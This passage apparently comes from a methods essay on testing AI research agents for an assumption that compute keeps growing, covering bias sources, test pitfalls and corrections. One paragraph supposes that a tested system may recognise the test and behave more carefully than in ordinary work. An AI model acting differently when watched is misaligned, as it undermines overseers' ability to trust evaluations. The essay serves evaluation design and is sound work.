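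Other systems already have some of the features this test needs. In *RSIGym* (2026), the agent can check its remaining budget at any time, and researchers can change the budget without changing the task. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents one A100 chip, 12 hours and $10 of model use, then gives the best run on each task the same amount again to continue. Comparing an agent's choices before and after the extension would show whether it plans differently with a larger budget.

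### Step 5: Find the source of a bias

If an AI researcher keeps giving answers that assume compute is growing, it may have learned the assumption in training, picked it up from papers it read during the task, or been led to it by how the laboratory organised its work. The laboratory can vary each of these separately to find the cause.

The papers given to the AI researcher are the easiest thing to vary. Wen, Si and colleagues limited their search tool to papers from before June 2024 so that it couldn't find the answers, and a similar filter could provide only old or only new papers. But age alone is a poor variable, because compute is still growing and even the newest papers come from a period of growth. A better test would compare papers about frontier training with papers about small, fixed compute budgets, matched for date and length.

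Suppose an AI researcher is given prompts that don't mention the outlook for compute. In this made-up example, it gives the growth answer 60% of the time with no papers, 75% after reading frontier papers and 35% after reading small-budget papers. Its reading would then strongly affect its answers, and the laboratory could correct much of the bias by changing what it reads. If all three figures were near 60%, the bias would more likely come from training.

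Results also depend on whether the system reads abstracts or summaries of whole papers. Wen, Si and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 only the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42% to 39% and made it favour older ideas. Summaries of whole papers raised accuracy to 53% and reduced this preference. If a laboratory gave its system abstracts of old papers and full summaries of new ones, it could mistake the effect of this difference for a bias about compute.

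New information can also hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to bias. The speedrun record that used FlexAttention relied on a library that may have come out after the models' training data ended. When Zhao, Magka and colleagues added documentation for it to the prompt, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.09 to 0.07. The models may have been bad at using unfamiliar material. Prime Intellect also tried a tool for searching papers in a few runs and had the impression that the models were slightly more creative without it.

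To test for bias from training, a laboratory could compare models whose training data ended at different times. Prime Intellect's 18 models differ in this way but also in ability, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would further train copies of one model on different collections of papers, then give all the copies the same prompts.

How an agent's work is organised can matter as much as which model it uses. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to keep a change if it improved the current best design and discard it otherwise, a rule that almost forces an agent to make small, safe changes. When they gave the agent access to the literature and permission to edit code, the share of its experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, with the same underlying model. The cause is uncertain because they changed several things at once and did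 only one run.

*FML-bench* (2026) has a better design for this question. It compares six research agents that all use GPT-5.4, on 18 tasks with 100 steps each, so differences come from the agents' strategies and not the model. Giving these agents the paired outlooks would show whether some ways of organising research make a system respond less to the outlook it is given.

### How the test could mislead

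**Compliance with the prompt.** A system may change its answer because the prompt emphasizes flat compute and seems to call for a change. Control pairs catch the obvious cases. In the example, if 24 of the 30 wrong changes on controls were towards the option that used less compute when compute was flat, the system would be responding to the prompt's emphasis. If the changes went equally in both directions, they would look more like noise. The laboratory can also make the compute outlook less conspicuous, for instance by putting it in a table of planned chip purchases.

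Even sincere compliance is limited evidence, because a system that perfectly follows a stated outlook could still assume compute growth when nobody states one. This is why the version without an outlook matters.

**Memorised papers.** A system that has read Wang and Kanamori's paper could remember that eight passes did better at 520 million parameters. METR notes that starting agents from the latest record can prevent direct copying in the speedrun, but that help from related papers is harder to rule out. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private for this reason. A laboratory could go further and build its answer key from its own unpublished scaling experiments. Disguising the methods' names and supplying made-up loss curves also removes the advantage of memory, but the test then measures only reasoning.

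The system may recognise that it is being tested, since two hundred prompts share the same structure, and take more care over its answers than it does in ordinary work. The action test in Step 4 is harder to recognise, but the system may still do so. Testers can also search the system's records of ordinary work for decisions that depended on the size of a later run, and see whether those decisions match its test answers.

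**Too few crossing points.** A laboratory could get 120 sensitive pairs by writing 20 versions of six questions, but these wouldn't provide 120 independent pieces of evidence. If the results for versions of the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, and there are $k$ versions of each, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 20 versions of each crossing point and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 120 pairs provide about as much information as 25 independent pairs. If the same is true of the controls, the interval in the example widens from 3 to 27 points to roughly −11 to 41, which includes zero, so the result no longer shows a difference. With 60 crossing points and two versions of each, the interval would be about 2 to 28 points.

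The answer key has far fewer than 60 usable rows. This is probably the biggest obstacle to the test, and adding prompts won't fix it. *SLDBench v2* could help because its source data contain hundreds of thousands of results from runs of different sizes, which someone could search for pairs of methods whose ranking reverses within the measured range. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) describes a way to choose the most useful runs for fitting a scaling law. On one dataset, this technique found settings with a low loss using 1% of the usual compute for fitting. It could suggest where to look for a reversal, but someone would still have to train models at scales on both sides to confirm it.

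### Corrections

The simplest correction is to tell the system its budget and the size of the run that its experiments are meant to inform. *RSIGym* shows that reporting the budget after every step is easy to implement. But this information may not be enough. Meng and colleagues' agents saw how much of their budget each experiment would use and knew that they had to predict larger runs, yet they still chose experiments whose results couldn't support the prediction.

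An explicit instruction to retest may do more. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent carried settings from its small model to a larger one without comment, and retested them only after a person told it to retune the training recipe at the new scale. They suggest recording the scale and dataset next to every finding, and automatically retesting the most important findings whenever either changes. They haven't tried this, and one run is weak evidence, but the rule would be easy to adopt. If compute stops growing, a change in the planned run should also trigger a retest, because the current experiments might stay the same.

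Labelling training examples with their compute budgets would apply the same idea to judges. The calculation with methods X and Y shows how much a judge could gain in principle, but in practice budget data are incomplete and the point at which one method overtakes another is less clear. A fair trial would train two judges on the same pairs of ideas, include the compute budgets for only one of them, and compare their answers on questions from the key. The labels would have worked if the judge trained with them did better on sensitive pairs and no worse on controls.

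A laboratory can also train or prompt a model to decide which ideas deserve a full test. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added such a model to a research agent with a fixed budget for running experiments. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the model could run small pilot experiments first. With either version, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without help, a saving of over a third that would be very useful on a plateau. But a model that relied on small pilots could reject ideas that work only at full size. The laboratory could use the answer key to check for that too.

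The correction with the best evidence is to test and report gains at several scales. Meng and colleagues compared simple rules for choosing which experiments to run, fitting the same formula to the results each time. One rule chose the cheapest experiments for each kind of model. Another spread its choices across each model's cost range, including the most expensive runs. With a budget of 2% of the full cost, the median $R^2$ was −1.46 for the cheapest experiments and about zero for the spread. The cheapest experiments did worse because small runs of many models show little about how each one changes with scale. Spreading the experiments avoided such bad predictions, but an $R^2$ of zero is still poor.

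Reporting results at several scales helps only if the researchers tune the models properly at each scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are unusually hard to tune, and that finding the true trend may take hundreds of combinations of settings, while researchers usually try only a few. It also cites work showing that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. The answer key may be unreliable for the same reason, since most of Wang and Kanamori's smaller models are below that size.

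If papers routinely reported a method's gain at three or more sizes, along with the compute for each, AI researchers could see how the method's advantage changes instead of only that it won. Judges could learn from the reported budgets. Some of the results would also include crossing points, which would make the test more reliable.
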